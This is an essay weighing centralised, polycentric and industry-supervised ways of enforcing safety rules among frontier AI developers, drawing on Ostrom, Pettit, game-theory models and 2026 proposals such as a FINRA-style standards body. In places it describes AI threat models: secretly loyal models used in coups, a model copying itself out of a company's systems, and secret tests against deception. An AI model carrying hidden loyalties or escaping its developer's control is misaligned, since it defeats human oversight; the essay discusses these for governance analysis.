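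An otherwise appreciative ProMarket essay points out that Stigler overclaimed. He admitted that his statistics on occupational licensing were not robust, and over half of the estimates were not significant. A milder version of his theory seems more useful. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's view that safety rules can do good overall and still favour large firms. Large companies can afford American drug approval far more easily than small innovators, and the costs of the 2010 banking reforms led many smaller banks to leave the business. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's bill could make AI safer and also help Anthropic.

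A body can also come to serve its own leaders. In *Oligarchy*, an extract from his 1911 study of socialist parties and trade unions, the sociologist Robert Michels asked why organisations founded on equality ended up with bosses. At first the members kept tight control. The leagues of Italian farm workers elected a chief only with four-fifths of the votes, and he could not negotiate with employers until every member had signed his written authority. But thousands of members could not meet to settle everything, so growing organisations delegated more. The work became technical and the delegates became paid experts. Members could no longer follow what their leaders did, and the leaders used their position to keep challengers out. "Who says organization, says oligarchy," Michels wrote, and he thought this applied even to anarchists.

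This argument concerns all five powers, since it is about who will exercise whatever powers a body has. In a pact among frontier developers, the problem would be expertise rather than size. There are few enough developers to meet in one room, but if only the evaluators understand the tests, neither legislators nor voters can check their work.

Michels exaggerated how inevitable this is. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes an American printers' union whose members regularly voted one party out of office and another in. Michels himself observed that a state has to tolerate more dissent than a party does, because rival parties are always fighting within it. An AI authority would therefore be easier to hold to account if many of the people who understand its work were employed elsewhere.

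The anarchist Mikhail Bakunin, in *What is Authority* (1870), rejected rule by experts, even brilliant and honest ones. He imagined an academy of great scientists that made society's laws, and raised three objections. He argued that science is always incomplete, so its latest findings are too narrow a basis for governing people's lives. People who obey laws they revere but don't understand no longer govern themselves. The academy would also soon abandon science and work to keep society dependent on the academy's rule.

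Bakunin's objections apply to the powers to write rules and to judge breaches. He was happy to consult experts, such as a cobbler about boots or an engineer about railways, as long as he could compare several opinions and decide for himself. A regulator could follow his example by commissioning evaluations from two independent teams. But it is harder to justify leaving the final decision to developers, because a developer that ignores virologists endangers people who had no say, while someone who ignores a cobbler hurts only himself.

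### The doorkeeper

These writers all expect a central authority to do something wrong. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, the philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to object even if it never does. In Hobbes's view, as Pettit describes it, people lose their freedom only when something blocks what they want to do, which implies that prisoners could free themselves by learning to like prison. Isaiah Berlin compared options to doors and thought a choice was free only if all of them were open, including those the person does not intend to use. Pettit argues that open doors are not enough if a doorkeeper could shut any of them, because people can then walk through only with the doorkeeper's permission. He calls this domination, which means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not they use it.

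The concern about domination applies most strongly to the power to order a stop, but it also applies to penalties, because Pettit counts a penalty as replacing one option with a worse one. Even the freedom of a company worth nearly a trillion dollars matters here, because an official who can stop its next model at will can also ask it for favours, such as data about its users or a chatbot that is kinder to the governing party. The company would understand the risk of refusing even if the official made no threat.

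The settled laws and impartial judges that Locke wanted can reduce an authority's power to dominate. However, no legislature can foresee every emergency, so any authority that can respond to unexpected dangers will keep some discretion, and with it some of that power.

### What advanced AI adds

Rulers have always needed other people. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, officials can refuse to carry out orders, and coups can fail because too few people cooperate. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), argue that advanced AI could remove this check by doing these people's work. They describe three dangers:

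- leaders might deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally instead of to the law;
- insiders at a developer might build a secret loyalty into a model that armies and ministries later use;
- a small group might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design or hacking.

An enforcement body that can choose whom to stop could bring about the third danger by stopping every developer at the frontier except a favoured company or a government project. However, outsiders are unlikely to discover a secret loyalty without inspecting the model, and *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends audits to detect such loyalties, along with sharing powerful capabilities among several parties. The paper therefore supports monitoring by more than one body, without letting any of them choose whom to stop.

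The most concentrated arrangement would be a single Western project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Forethought, the research organisation that published the paper on coups, examined this idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Merging the Western developers would end the race among them but might lead China to race harder. A government could guard one project more closely, but spies would have more reason to target it. Forethought was unsure how these effects would balance out. It was more confident that a single project would concentrate power, since there would be no rivals to check it, and tentatively concluded that such a project was a bad idea.

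This conclusion does not necessarily apply to a regulator that paces several separate developers. A limit on the pace of development that mainly slows the leader would preserve competition by keeping the others close behind. Long queues or high compliance costs that mainly slow the smaller developers would move the industry towards a single project, even if nobody chose that outcome.

### Buterin's alternative

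Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, fears both concentrated power and AI itself. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves and do not depend on a central controller. Examples include better indoor air to slow pandemics and software that programmers can mathematically prove is secure. He calls this d/acc, in which the "d" stands for defensive or decentralised, among other things. If defences were good enough, society could survive a reckless developer without controlling every developer.

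Defence is an attractive answer because the same protections work against criminals, rival states and an abusive government. But the protections have to be ready before the attacks, and attackers may have a lasting advantage in some fields. For example, a single successful release of an engineered virus could force defenders to get vaccines to billions of people.

Buterin accepted in *d/acc: one year later* (2025) that defensive technology might not be enough on its own. He would start by making the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. If that proved too weak, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would keep running only if three international bodies signed an authorisation every week. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies could not keep one company's chips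 running while shutting down another's.

The chips would need signatures from all three bodies, so any one body could stop every chip by refusing to sign. That is an enormous power, and a system that includes it would not strictly be free of centralised control. But the power would be hard to use to favour particular developers, unless someone had a hidden stock of chips without the lock.

### Whether liability and openness are enough

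Most opponents of a central authority want weaker controls than Buterin's switch. Sacks, for example, would rely on product liability. Liability has the advantage of providing the price that was missing from Hayek's argument. A developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to use what its engineers know, without a regulator having to know it too.

As Mowshowitz noted, a company cannot pay more in damages than it has. Suppose a training run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The average cost to society is $10 billion. A developer worth $1 trillion can lose at most that much, so its own average cost is only $1 billion. A precaution that removed the risk for $3 billion would be well worth it for society, but not for the company. Compulsory insurance would help with smaller accidents, but insurers can't pay $10 trillion either.

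Gabriel Weil, a law professor, offers a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would let courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse, so that developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. In the example, these damages have to add $9 billion to the developer's average cost. If the same precaution would also prevent a smaller accident, the amount needed depends on how likely that accident is:

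| Chance of a smaller accident | Extra damages needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | $18 billion |
| 10% | $90 billion |
| 1% | $900 billion |

Weil's proposal could therefore work well for dangers that usually give some warning. The attack on Hugging Face in July might be the kind of accident he has in mind, if a court agreed that it could have been much worse. But when warnings are rare, the damages approach the value of the whole company. Damages also cannot reverse some harms, such as deaths, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be nobody left to sue.

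Competition and voluntary standards do even less about such harms. Competition lets customers leave a developer that treats them badly, but it does not protect anyone else, and it also drives the race. Standards are an easy way for engineers to share what they have learned, but a developer that thinks the danger is exaggerated can ignore them, and that developer may be the one most likely to cause a disaster.

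Open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, do the most to spread power. Neither a company nor a government can cut off someone who already has a copy. But that also means nobody can recall an open model if it turns out to help people make biological weapons. Openness is therefore safest when defences are already strong or when the model is well short of dangerous. It also depends on companies that can afford to train a large model and are willing to give it away, and they can choose not to release the next one.

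### Rulers nobody appointed

A group that refuses to create an authority can still end up being ruled. The political scientist Jo Freeman described how this happened in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* (1972), about women's liberation groups in the United States that had rejected formal leadership. Members differed in their talents, free time and friendships, so informal structures formed anyway. Friends in effect decided matters by discussing them between meetings. Other members could not tell how to gain influence, because there were no official rules for doing so. Journalists looking for a spokeswoman picked one themselves. Since the groups had never appointed these leaders, they had no procedure for removing them.

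Freeman recommended that groups spread authority and information widely instead of having a single boss. She wanted them to delegate specific tasks, rotate the jobs, and make the people who do them answerable to the group. She also accepted that small, like-minded groups with a definite task can manage without much structure, though frontier developers, while few, are not like-minded.

The heads of a few companies would probably be the informal rulers of an unregulated AI industry. Training a frontier model costs so much that few organisations can attempt it. The successful ones can spend their revenue on more chips and researchers, and they can use their best models to develop the next ones before anyone else has access. Recursive self-improvement could then leave one company far ahead.

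Such a company would hold versions of all five powers over its own technology. It would write its safety policy, monitor its own models, judge whether it had followed the policy, discipline its staff, and decide whether to stop. It could also cut off businesses that had come to depend on its models, which would make it a doorkeeper in Pettit's sense. Customers can switch only while a rival of similar quality exists, and people who never bought anything from the company have no way to escape its power.

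The public cannot replace a developer's chief executive, though shareholders and boards sometimes can. Voters can elect a legislature that abolishes a bad agency, but that legislature could restrain a dominant developer only by using the kind of public power that opponents of regulation wanted to avoid.

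## The case for enforcement by many independent centres

The political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom thought that the choice between one authority and none left out most of the ways people govern themselves. In 1961 Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren described American metropolitan areas as polycentric, meaning that they had "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other". They argued that separate centres can work as one system if they compete, make contracts with one another and have somewhere to take their disputes. They were replying to critics who saw chaos in the many separate cities and agencies and wanted to merge them.

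Polycentric governance is rule by several partly independent centres, none of which commands all the others. These centres can include courts and governments. In the 1970s, Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested the idea by studying police forces in cities such as Indianapolis, Chicago and St Louis. They found no case in which a large central department did better than small ones serving similar neighbourhoods. However, policing worked best where many forces patrolled and only a few organisations ran the crime laboratories and radio systems, so the right number of centres depended on the task.

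The five powers of enforcement could also go to different centres. Developers might write the rules of a pact together, two rival groups of evaluators might monitor it, and a panel of arbitrators might judge breaches. Cloud companies could then penalise an offender by refusing it chips, and insurers by refusing it cover.

But competition between regulators could make them worse, because a developer that moves to a laxer regulator leaves most of the danger with other people. Competition helped in American cities because residents who disliked their city's services could move to another, which gave officials a reason to do better.

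### Water in Castellón

Elinor Ostrom's best-known evidence comes from common-pool resources, such as fisheries and canals. It is hard to keep people out of them, and whatever one user takes is gone for the rest. Hardin's pasture is an example, and he thought its users could not preserve it without coercion. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) studied places where users had preserved such resources for centuries, including the irrigated plains of eastern Spain.

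In fifteenth-century Castellón, about 1,000 farmers took turns to draw water, in a rotation of roughly two weeks. Each had about 25 chances a year to take water illegally, or 25,000 in all, and the records show about 200 thefts, a rate of 0.8 per cent. Guards surely missed some thefts, but even if they missed three out of four, the farmers obeyed the rules about 97 per cent of the time.

The law allowed large fines, but the farmers usually paid a few pennies at most, depending on the offence and how hard times were. In a drought, an honest farmer might be desperate enough to steal once, and a harsh fine would have turned him against the guards and the system. Guards patrolled constantly, offenders had to answer for their conduct in public, and their accusers kept a third of the fine. Two-thirds of the offenders in a given year never appear in the book again.

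These communities also needed rulers who left them alone. In nearby Alicante, the Crown took over the farmers' dam in 1739 and kept it for a century. After it gave the dam back, the farmers waited another 25 years for the right to choose their own officials.

*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) describes how many developing countries nationalised their forests and water in the 1950s and 1960s. Local rules lost their legal force, but the governments had too few staff to enforce new ones, so anyone could take what they liked. In Nepal, farmers who ran their own canals of mud, timber and sticks grew more than those who depended on concrete canals run by national agencies. A federal AI law could do similar harm if it overrode state laws and private pacts without paying for enough inspectors.

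### The eight principles

Ostrom first hoped to find particular rules that worked everywhere, but the rules varied too much between successful communities. She instead found eight broader features that long-lived systems shared and failed ones lacked. When Michael Cox and colleagues later reviewed more than 100 studies, about two-thirds supported her list. The table compares her list with frontier AI today.

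| Principle | Counterpart among frontier developers |
|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Partial. A threshold for computing power or revenue can define the members, but newcomers can enter, and nobody knows how much racing is safe. |
| 2. Rules that fit local conditions and share costs in proportion to benefits | None yet. A common speed limit would cost some developers far more than others. |
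| 3. Most people affected by the rules can help to change them | None. Developers could vote on a pact, but most of the people at risk work elsewhere. |
| 4. Monitors who are users themselves or answer to them | Partial. Embedded evaluators would monitor a company, but they do not answer to its rivals. |
| 5. Graduated sanctions, which start small and rise with repeated or serious breaches | None among developers. The European Commission can fine them, but it is an outside authority. |
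| 6. Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | None. A court case can outlast the training run in dispute. |
| 7. A government that lets users make their own rules | Doubtful. Competition law may forbid a pact. |
| 8. Several layers of organisation where the resource is part of a larger system | Partial. States, countries and the EU have rules, but developers have no pact of their own beneath them. |

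Developers could fill most of the gaps if they wanted to, for example by setting up a panel of arbitrators or a scale of fines. The exception is the third gap, because a pact among companies cannot include everyone it affects as a member.

The principles fit some other parts of AI better. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, applies them to pooled data, shared computing power and openly licensed models. A data cooperative, for instance, has a list of members and a defined resource for them to manage. Developers who agree to slow down share only a danger, which falls mostly on other people.

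### Talking and fining in the laboratory

Real canals differ in too many ways to show which of these features matters most, so in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tried to reproduce the problem in a laboratory. Their title refers to Hobbes's claim that covenants without the sword are only words.

Eight players each received tokens every round and divided them between a safe investment and a shared pool. The first tokens in the pool earned a good return, but every extra token lowered the return on all the others. Compared with the safe investment, the group's gain from putting *X* tokens into the pool was proportional to *X*(72 − *X*), which is highest at 36 tokens and falls to zero at 72. Game theory predicted that selfish players would each put in 8 tokens, or 64 in all, and earn about 40 per cent of the greatest possible gain.

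The experimenters then varied what players could do about it:

- **Talk.** Players met face to face, then went back to their terminals and decided in private. They later saw only the group's total, so they could scold a cheat but not identify one.
- **Imposed sanctions.** Players could not talk, but any of them could pay a fee to fine another player.
- **Chosen sanctions.** Players talked once and decided whether to adopt a system of fines.

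The table combines results from this line of experiments. Ostrom gives the figures for players who could neither talk to nor fine each other, and *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource* (Mestelman et al., 2014) gives those for players who could talk before every round.

| Condition | Share of the greatest possible gain |
|---|---|
| No talk and no fines | 37% with 10 tokens each, −3% with 25 |
| Talk before every round | Nearly 100% with 10 tokens each, about 60% with 25 |
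| Imposed sanctions | Higher before fees and fines, much lower after them |
| Chosen sanctions | About 90% after fines |

Talk and fines both had an effect, although standard theory predicts that neither should, since nobody enforces a promise and whoever pays to punish a cheat mostly helps other people. But players who couldn't talk fined each other far too much, and a few seem to have done so in revenge. Groups that chose their own fines did far better than groups that had fines imposed on them, and they rarely had to fine anyone. This may be partly because groups that agree to fine their own members are more cooperative to begin with.

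The evidence for talk is stronger than the evidence for fines. Janssen, Lee and Tyson say that other laboratories have replicated both effects. However, a later experiment, *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, found that talking raised the yield but letting players punish one another did not, whether or not they could also talk. Researchers also ran a version of the game with villagers in Colombia who depended on local forests. Villages given an official limit, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection each round, took more from the forest than villages that had only talked.

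For AI developers, this suggests that a law against rivals discussing their plans could rule out the method that works best, but also that talk will not be enough. Players with 25 tokens could gain more by cheating and do more damage, and with talk they achieved only about 60 per cent of the possible gain. Frontier developers have a great deal to invest, so they are probably closer to that case.

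### How long cheating can go unseen

Players in these experiments saw the group's total after every round, whereas a developer might hide a breach for months. To see how much the delay matters, suppose two companies play the earlier one-round race every month. Each gets 3 a month if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Let *d* be the weight a company gives to next month's payoff compared with this month's, so that at *d* = 0.9 a payoff of 10 next month is worth 9 now.

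A company that keeps its promise gets 3 every month, which is worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total. Suppose instead that it cheats, that nobody notices for *k* months, and that both companies then race for good. It gets 5 a month for *k* months and 1 a month after that, which is worth

(5 − 4*d*^*k*)/(1 − *d*).

Keeping the promise pays if 3 is at least 5 − 4*d*^*k*, or in other words if

*d*^*k* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

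At *d* = 0.9, this holds for six months of undetected cheating (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53) but fails at seven (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48).

If cheating stays hidden for 12 months, it is worth 38.7 in total and honesty is worth 30. A penalty has to make up the difference of 8.7. But the cheat pays it only after a year, when each unit is worth just 0.28 of a unit today, so the penalty has to be about 31. That is roughly ten months of the cooperative payoff, and longer delays soon make the penalty enormous:

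| Months before discovery | One-off penalty needed | In months of cooperative payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 12 | 4 |
| 12 | 31 | 10 |
| 18 | 93 | 31 |
| 24 | 211 | 70 |

The calculation assumes that a single breach ends cooperation for ever. Ostrom's team found no fishing or irrigation community that punished its members this way, and developers might not either, because both would gain by resuming cooperation. The punishment can be shorter if cheating is discovered quickly. After one month of cheating, two months of renewed racing are enough to outweigh the gain, but after six months of cheating, it takes 21. This may partly explain why fines of a few pennies were enough in Castellón, where guards and neighbours waiting for water could catch a farmer on the same day he opened his gate out of turn.

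The result also depends on the race lasting long enough for punishment to matter. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each month that something ends the race, such as a new invention that makes the pact irrelevant. The weight on next month then drops from 0.9 to 0.81, and the companies can tolerate only three months of hidden cheating.

The worst case is a breach that gives a company a decisive lead in the race. Suppose a company earns 3 a month if it keeps its promise, 5 a month while it cheats undetected, and, because of its lead, at least 3 a month after it is discovered. Cheating then earns it more on average, however patient it is. To deter such a breach, the pact would have to catch the company before its lead became decisive or take its money in advance, because afterwards the company could be too powerful for anyone to collect a fine.

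### Promises that companies are free to refuse

The calculation covers companies that have already promised. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models companies that can also refuse. It simulates a population of 100 players who race in pairs and tend to copy whoever does well.

In the main example, each pair of players races through about 100 steps of development for a prize of 10,000. At every step, a player can take safety precautions at a cost of 1, or skip them and move 1.5 times as fast. The players also share a small income along the way. But a player that skips the precautions may lose everything in a disaster, and the best policy depends on how likely that is.

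If both players are careful, they split the prize. If both are reckless, they win prizes 1.5 times as fast but keep them only when there is no disaster. Leaving aside the small costs and income, recklessness is better for the pair if 1.5 × (1 − the risk) is more than 1, which means a risk below 33 per cent. But individual players stay reckless until the risk reaches about 78 per cent, because a reckless player racing a careful one takes the whole prize. Between 33 and 78 per cent, both players are reckless even though both would do better if both were careful.

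Han and colleagues then let each player offer, before the race, a pledge to take precautions. The pledge binds the two players only if both make it. A player that pledges and then skips precautions is punished with a loss of speed. A player that refuses to pledge can skip them without punishment, but players who wanted a pledge will then skip them too.

With peer sanctions, the honest player punishes the cheat and loses some speed by doing so. If the honest player loses 0.3 in speed and the cheat loses 1, the results are good at every level of risk. When the risk is low, players refuse to pledge, and they race. As the risk rises, players who pledge and punish cheats dominate, and at still higher risks players are careful without any pledge. If punishing slows the honest player as much as the cheat, some players begin to pledge and then cheat.

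With institutional sanctions, an outside body slows a player that breaks its pledge without setting back the player's rival. The results are similar, with more safety in the middle range of risk and no loss of speed at low risk. Halving the punishment makes the middle range less safe. If the outside body punishes every reckless player, including those that never pledged, it also stops the racing at low risk that the researchers consider beneficial, an outcome they call over-regulation.

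But a disaster in this model harms only the player that caused it. If outsiders lost nine times as much as that player, reckless racing would be better overall only if the risk of disaster were below 3.3 per cent, rather than 33 per cent. Between those two figures, the freedom to refuse a pledge lets players risk other people's lives and money, and a rule that binds everyone no longer looks like over-regulation.

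Han and colleagues' model shows why refusing to pledge can be unattractive. A hold-out gives up the chance to race against a careful rival, because those who would have pledged race too. Unfortunately, the same response could let one hold-out restart a race among frontier developers. Han and colleagues studied pledges between only two players and left larger groups for later. They also assume that somebody makes punishment possible, through legal contracts or an institution that would probably have to be international. Their result therefore supports commitments without a powerful regulator only if someone else can enforce them.

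### Deciding in advance what to do

A pact also needs to cover what happens when safety measures fail. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that developers' policies concentrate on preventing accidents and say little about responding to them together. For example, a model might copy itself out of a company's systems but fail to make itself more capable. The developer, the cloud companies and the government would each have to act, and they might not have discussed how beforehand.

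Mengesha thinks companies underinvest in this kind of preparation because they bear the cost while everyone shares the benefit. He also cites experiments on climate change in which people stopped cooperating when they did not know how close they were to catastrophe, even though they understood the danger and would have preferred to cooperate. Nobody knows where the dangerous threshold is for AI either, but developers can still tell one another what they would do if certain things happened.

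He proposes a Scenario Response Registry, which would work as follows:

1. An independent panel with changing members writes a set of scenarios.
2. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies each file a plan. It says what would make them act, what they would do, and what money and staff they have set aside for it.
3. A public authority compares the plans and points out gaps and conflicts.
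4. Drills and real incidents show what the panel should change.

Good plans could earn a company lighter regulation, access to public computing power or government contracts. Companies could also post bonds, which they would forfeit if they failed to act as promised.

Bonds are a promising way to collect a fine from a developer that wins the race, because someone else already holds the money. In the example with 12 months of hidden cheating, the bond would have to be worth about ten months of the cooperative payoff. It would still not deter a developer that expected to win the race outright by cheating, if winning were worth more than the bond. Someone also has to decide when a company has broken its promise, and whoever decides would have real power over the company.

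Mengesha would let countries, pairs of countries or groups of companies start their own registries and make them compatible later. He calls this polycentric, though a public authority would run each registry. A registry's main power would be to collect information, which is much easier to accept than a power to stop training runs. He admits that it cannot guarantee compliance. Companies might file plans they have no intention of following, or influence the choice of scenarios, and everyone might feel safer than they are. He also notes that Anthropic's policy let it relax its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without such safeguards. Announcing this in advance helps others predict what Anthropic will do, but it could also spread one company's carelessness to the rest.

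### Developers are not farmers

Frontier developers seem suited to self-government in some ways. They are few, they follow each other closely, and each would quickly notice a rival's new model. The communities Ostrom studied often had hundreds of members. But *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, her chapter in an economics handbook, lists the effects of group size and of differences among members as unsolved puzzles, so four very different companies may not cooperate more easily than 1,000 similar farmers.

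A farmer who stole water in Castellón harmed other farmers, who helped make the rules and choose the guards. A reckless developer mostly endangers people outside the industry, so developers might run a fair and well-enforced pact that accepts far too much risk to everyone else. A polycentric system can include centres that represent outsiders, such as courts, state attorneys general and foreign regulators. But such a system is no longer self-government by the industry, and these centres need the power to inspect developers and reject their rules.

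Newcomers are another problem. The farmers' land lay along the canals, so everyone knew who was entitled to water. Ostrom found that successful communities tended to admit people who lived nearby and would need the resource for a long time. A new AI developer needs only money, chips and skilled staff, and it may gain most by entering while the others hold back. Chip makers and cloud companies could refuse to supply developers that had not joined the pact, but these suppliers are also few, and they would then decide who may build frontier AI.

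The hardest difference to overcome is that one breach might be irreversible. Ostrom regarded every new rule as an experiment that might fail. She liked having many communities try different rules at once, because they could copy what worked, and a failure in one community did not ruin the others. This is a good reason to let developers and regulators experiment with evaluations or incident reports, but it gives little support for experimenting with how to contain a model that could do irreversible harm.

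Adding more centres can raise or lower the chance that a catastrophic breach is missed, depending on how they divide the work. If five regulators each supervise a different developer, and each has a 2 per cent chance a year of missing a catastrophic breach, the chance that at least one of them misses one is almost 10 per cent a year. But if two evaluators watch the same developer, and each would miss a breach 10 per cent of the time, both will miss it only 1 per cent of the time, provided their mistakes are independent.

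Ostrom wanted the centres in a polycentric system to overlap considerably, and for AI the overlap seems to matter more than the number of centres. Overlap only helps if the evaluators are independent, and two groups that use the same tests and depend on the same funder may not be. With overlapping evaluators, developers may also have more safe training runs halted. If either of two independent evaluators can halt a run, and each wrongly halts 5 per cent of safe ones, almost 10 per cent of safe runs will stop.

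## The case for an industry body under government supervision

Evaluators with overlapping responsibilities will sometimes disagree about whether a training run is safe, and someone has to decide whether it goes ahead. A government agency may not understand the models well enough to decide, and developers have too much to gain from approving it. Supporters of a middle view would give the decision to a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry runs or funds to make and enforce rules for its members. The government would approve the body's powers, and could overrule it or take over if it failed.

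Most proposals copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is a non-profit funded by the firms it regulates (Deutscher, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*, 2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules before they take effect. A broker can appeal against a FINRA penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court.

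### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, who was then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version in July 2026. He told Bloomberg that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had been a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog*. Hassabis's essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, asks the United States to set up a standards body under federal oversight. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Most of the money would probably come from the industry, because the body would need first-rate researchers and a great deal of computing power. It would work as follows:

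1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks. Any model that scores above certain thresholds is "Frontier-class", whatever country it comes from and whether or not its weights are open. Other models are exempt.
2. Developers of frontier models voluntarily submit them up to 30 days before release. The body works with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, tries to get round its safeguards, or shows signs of deception.
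3. The body updates the tests, perhaps every quarter. Developers help to design them at first, but the body later writes its own and keeps them secret, so that nobody can train a model to pass them.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before its developer can deploy it in the US market.
5. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body coordinates a slowdown in development among the frontier developers.

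The body's share of the five enforcement powers would grow at each stage:

| Power | Voluntary stage | Mandatory stage | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Write rules** | Tests, thresholds and advice on good practice | The same, but the tests bind | Probably the terms of the slowdown |
| **Monitor** | Only models that developers submit | All frontier models before US release | Training too, though Hassabis describes no way to do it |
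| **Judge** | Test results, with no binding verdict | Pass or fail | Unspecified |
| **Penalise** | None | No fines proposed, but a failed model loses the US market | Unspecified |
| **Stop** | None | US releases | Development, if "coordinating" includes giving orders |

The last column is the vaguest and matters most. Hassabis would allow a slowdown "if deemed necessary", but he does not say who would decide. If the body only helps willing developers slow down together, it gives each of them the assurance missing in an assurance game, that the others will slow down too. The power to order an unwilling developer to slow down would give the body something close to centralised control, unless the developer could appeal. Hassabis mentions federal oversight but does not describe an appeal process.

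The mandatory stage also has a gap, because a developer would need approval to sell a model but not to use it privately to build the next one. The EU's rules have trouble covering the same conduct. David Robinson, who recently left a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, says in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) that new generations of models are now only weeks apart. If a new model arrived every eight weeks, a 30-day review would keep each one from customers for more than half of that time, while its developer could use it throughout.

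Hassabis expects the title "Frontier Lab" to carry prestige, but a developer could earn it just by building a capable enough model, so the body could not threaten to withdraw it from a developer that behaved badly. Giving the title only to developers that also follow the recommended practices would easily fix this, though the body would then have a modest power to penalise from the start.

### From a public body to a private one

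Hassabis showed his plan to nearly every major AI company before publishing it. Altman called it "thoughtful" and Musk called it a good starting point. Hassabis thought the plan was compatible with Amodei's ideas, and told Axios that he hoped to launch the body by the end of the year.

Bloomberg reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was considering an independent regulator like FINRA that would report to the SEC, according to a CNN story carried by Scripps News. The same story cites a Politico report that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had advised President Trump against the idea in a phone call that summer.

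李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* reports that the White House drafted an executive order, which stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find consensus in the industry before it would get involved. This gave any large company that disliked regulation a good chance of preventing it by continuing to disagree.

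The three companies went on without the government. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that they were working together, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information reported their plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA, which they hoped to launch by early 2027. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* lists what it would do:

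- support outside organisations that test models before release;
- write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents;
- define how the companies' voluntary commitments should work in practice;
- set the qualifications for independent auditors.

The working group was still debating whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members wanted it to because they thought the government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had too few resources. The plan would give SAFA the power to write rules and perhaps some power to monitor. Stan notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) that its enforcement powers were still undefined.

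The working group considered former officials from both the Trump and Biden administrations for chief executive, which might help SAFA to survive a change of government. Its possible scientific advisers show how hard it is to find independent experts in a small field. Beth Barnes runs METR, whose evaluators might need SAFA's approval. Paul Christiano advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. (Some of the people on these lists had not yet heard from the group, 李 reports.)

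SAFA would be a pact among three developers, with a permanent staff but no government supervisor, so it is no longer an example of the middle view. Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to take part in the first round of evaluations, so SAFA would also fail to cover some of the companies most likely to hold out.

By early December the three companies had not confirmed a launch. Hassabis had stopped running Google's AI work in August to become chair of Google DeepMind, and The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that he plans to spend more time on policy. The White House had adopted a weaker arrangement, a voluntary accord in September that Meta and Nvidia were willing to sign. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that six companies agreed under the accord to hire external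 auditors by the end of 2026. They will also "aim to" have independent committees of their boards review compliance by the end of January. The accord covers more of the industry than SAFA would, but each company chooses its own auditor and its own board judges the result.

### Regulators that compete

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would rather have several private regulators than one. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, while an industry that regulates itself does not answer to the public. Their solution is to let the government choose the goals and private companies work out how to reach them:

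1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
2. It licenses private regulators whose methods seem likely to achieve those outcomes.
3. Developers have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one.
4. The regulator writes detailed requirements for its clients, monitors them and enforces the requirements.
5. The government checks the results, and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short.

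A private regulator could win clients by inventing a test that takes two days instead of two weeks, whereas a government agency has less reason to speed up its tests. The arrangement also partly answers Hayek's objection, because the government only needs to know whether the regulators' clients are causing harm, not the best way to test a model.

The government may not find out in time that a licensed regulator is failing to control the worst dangers. Suppose the government accepts at most a 1 per cent chance a year that one regulator's clients will cause a catastrophe. If the real chance is 10 per cent, the regulator still has a 59 per cent chance of getting through five years without a catastrophe (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), and during that time it would appear to deserve its licence.

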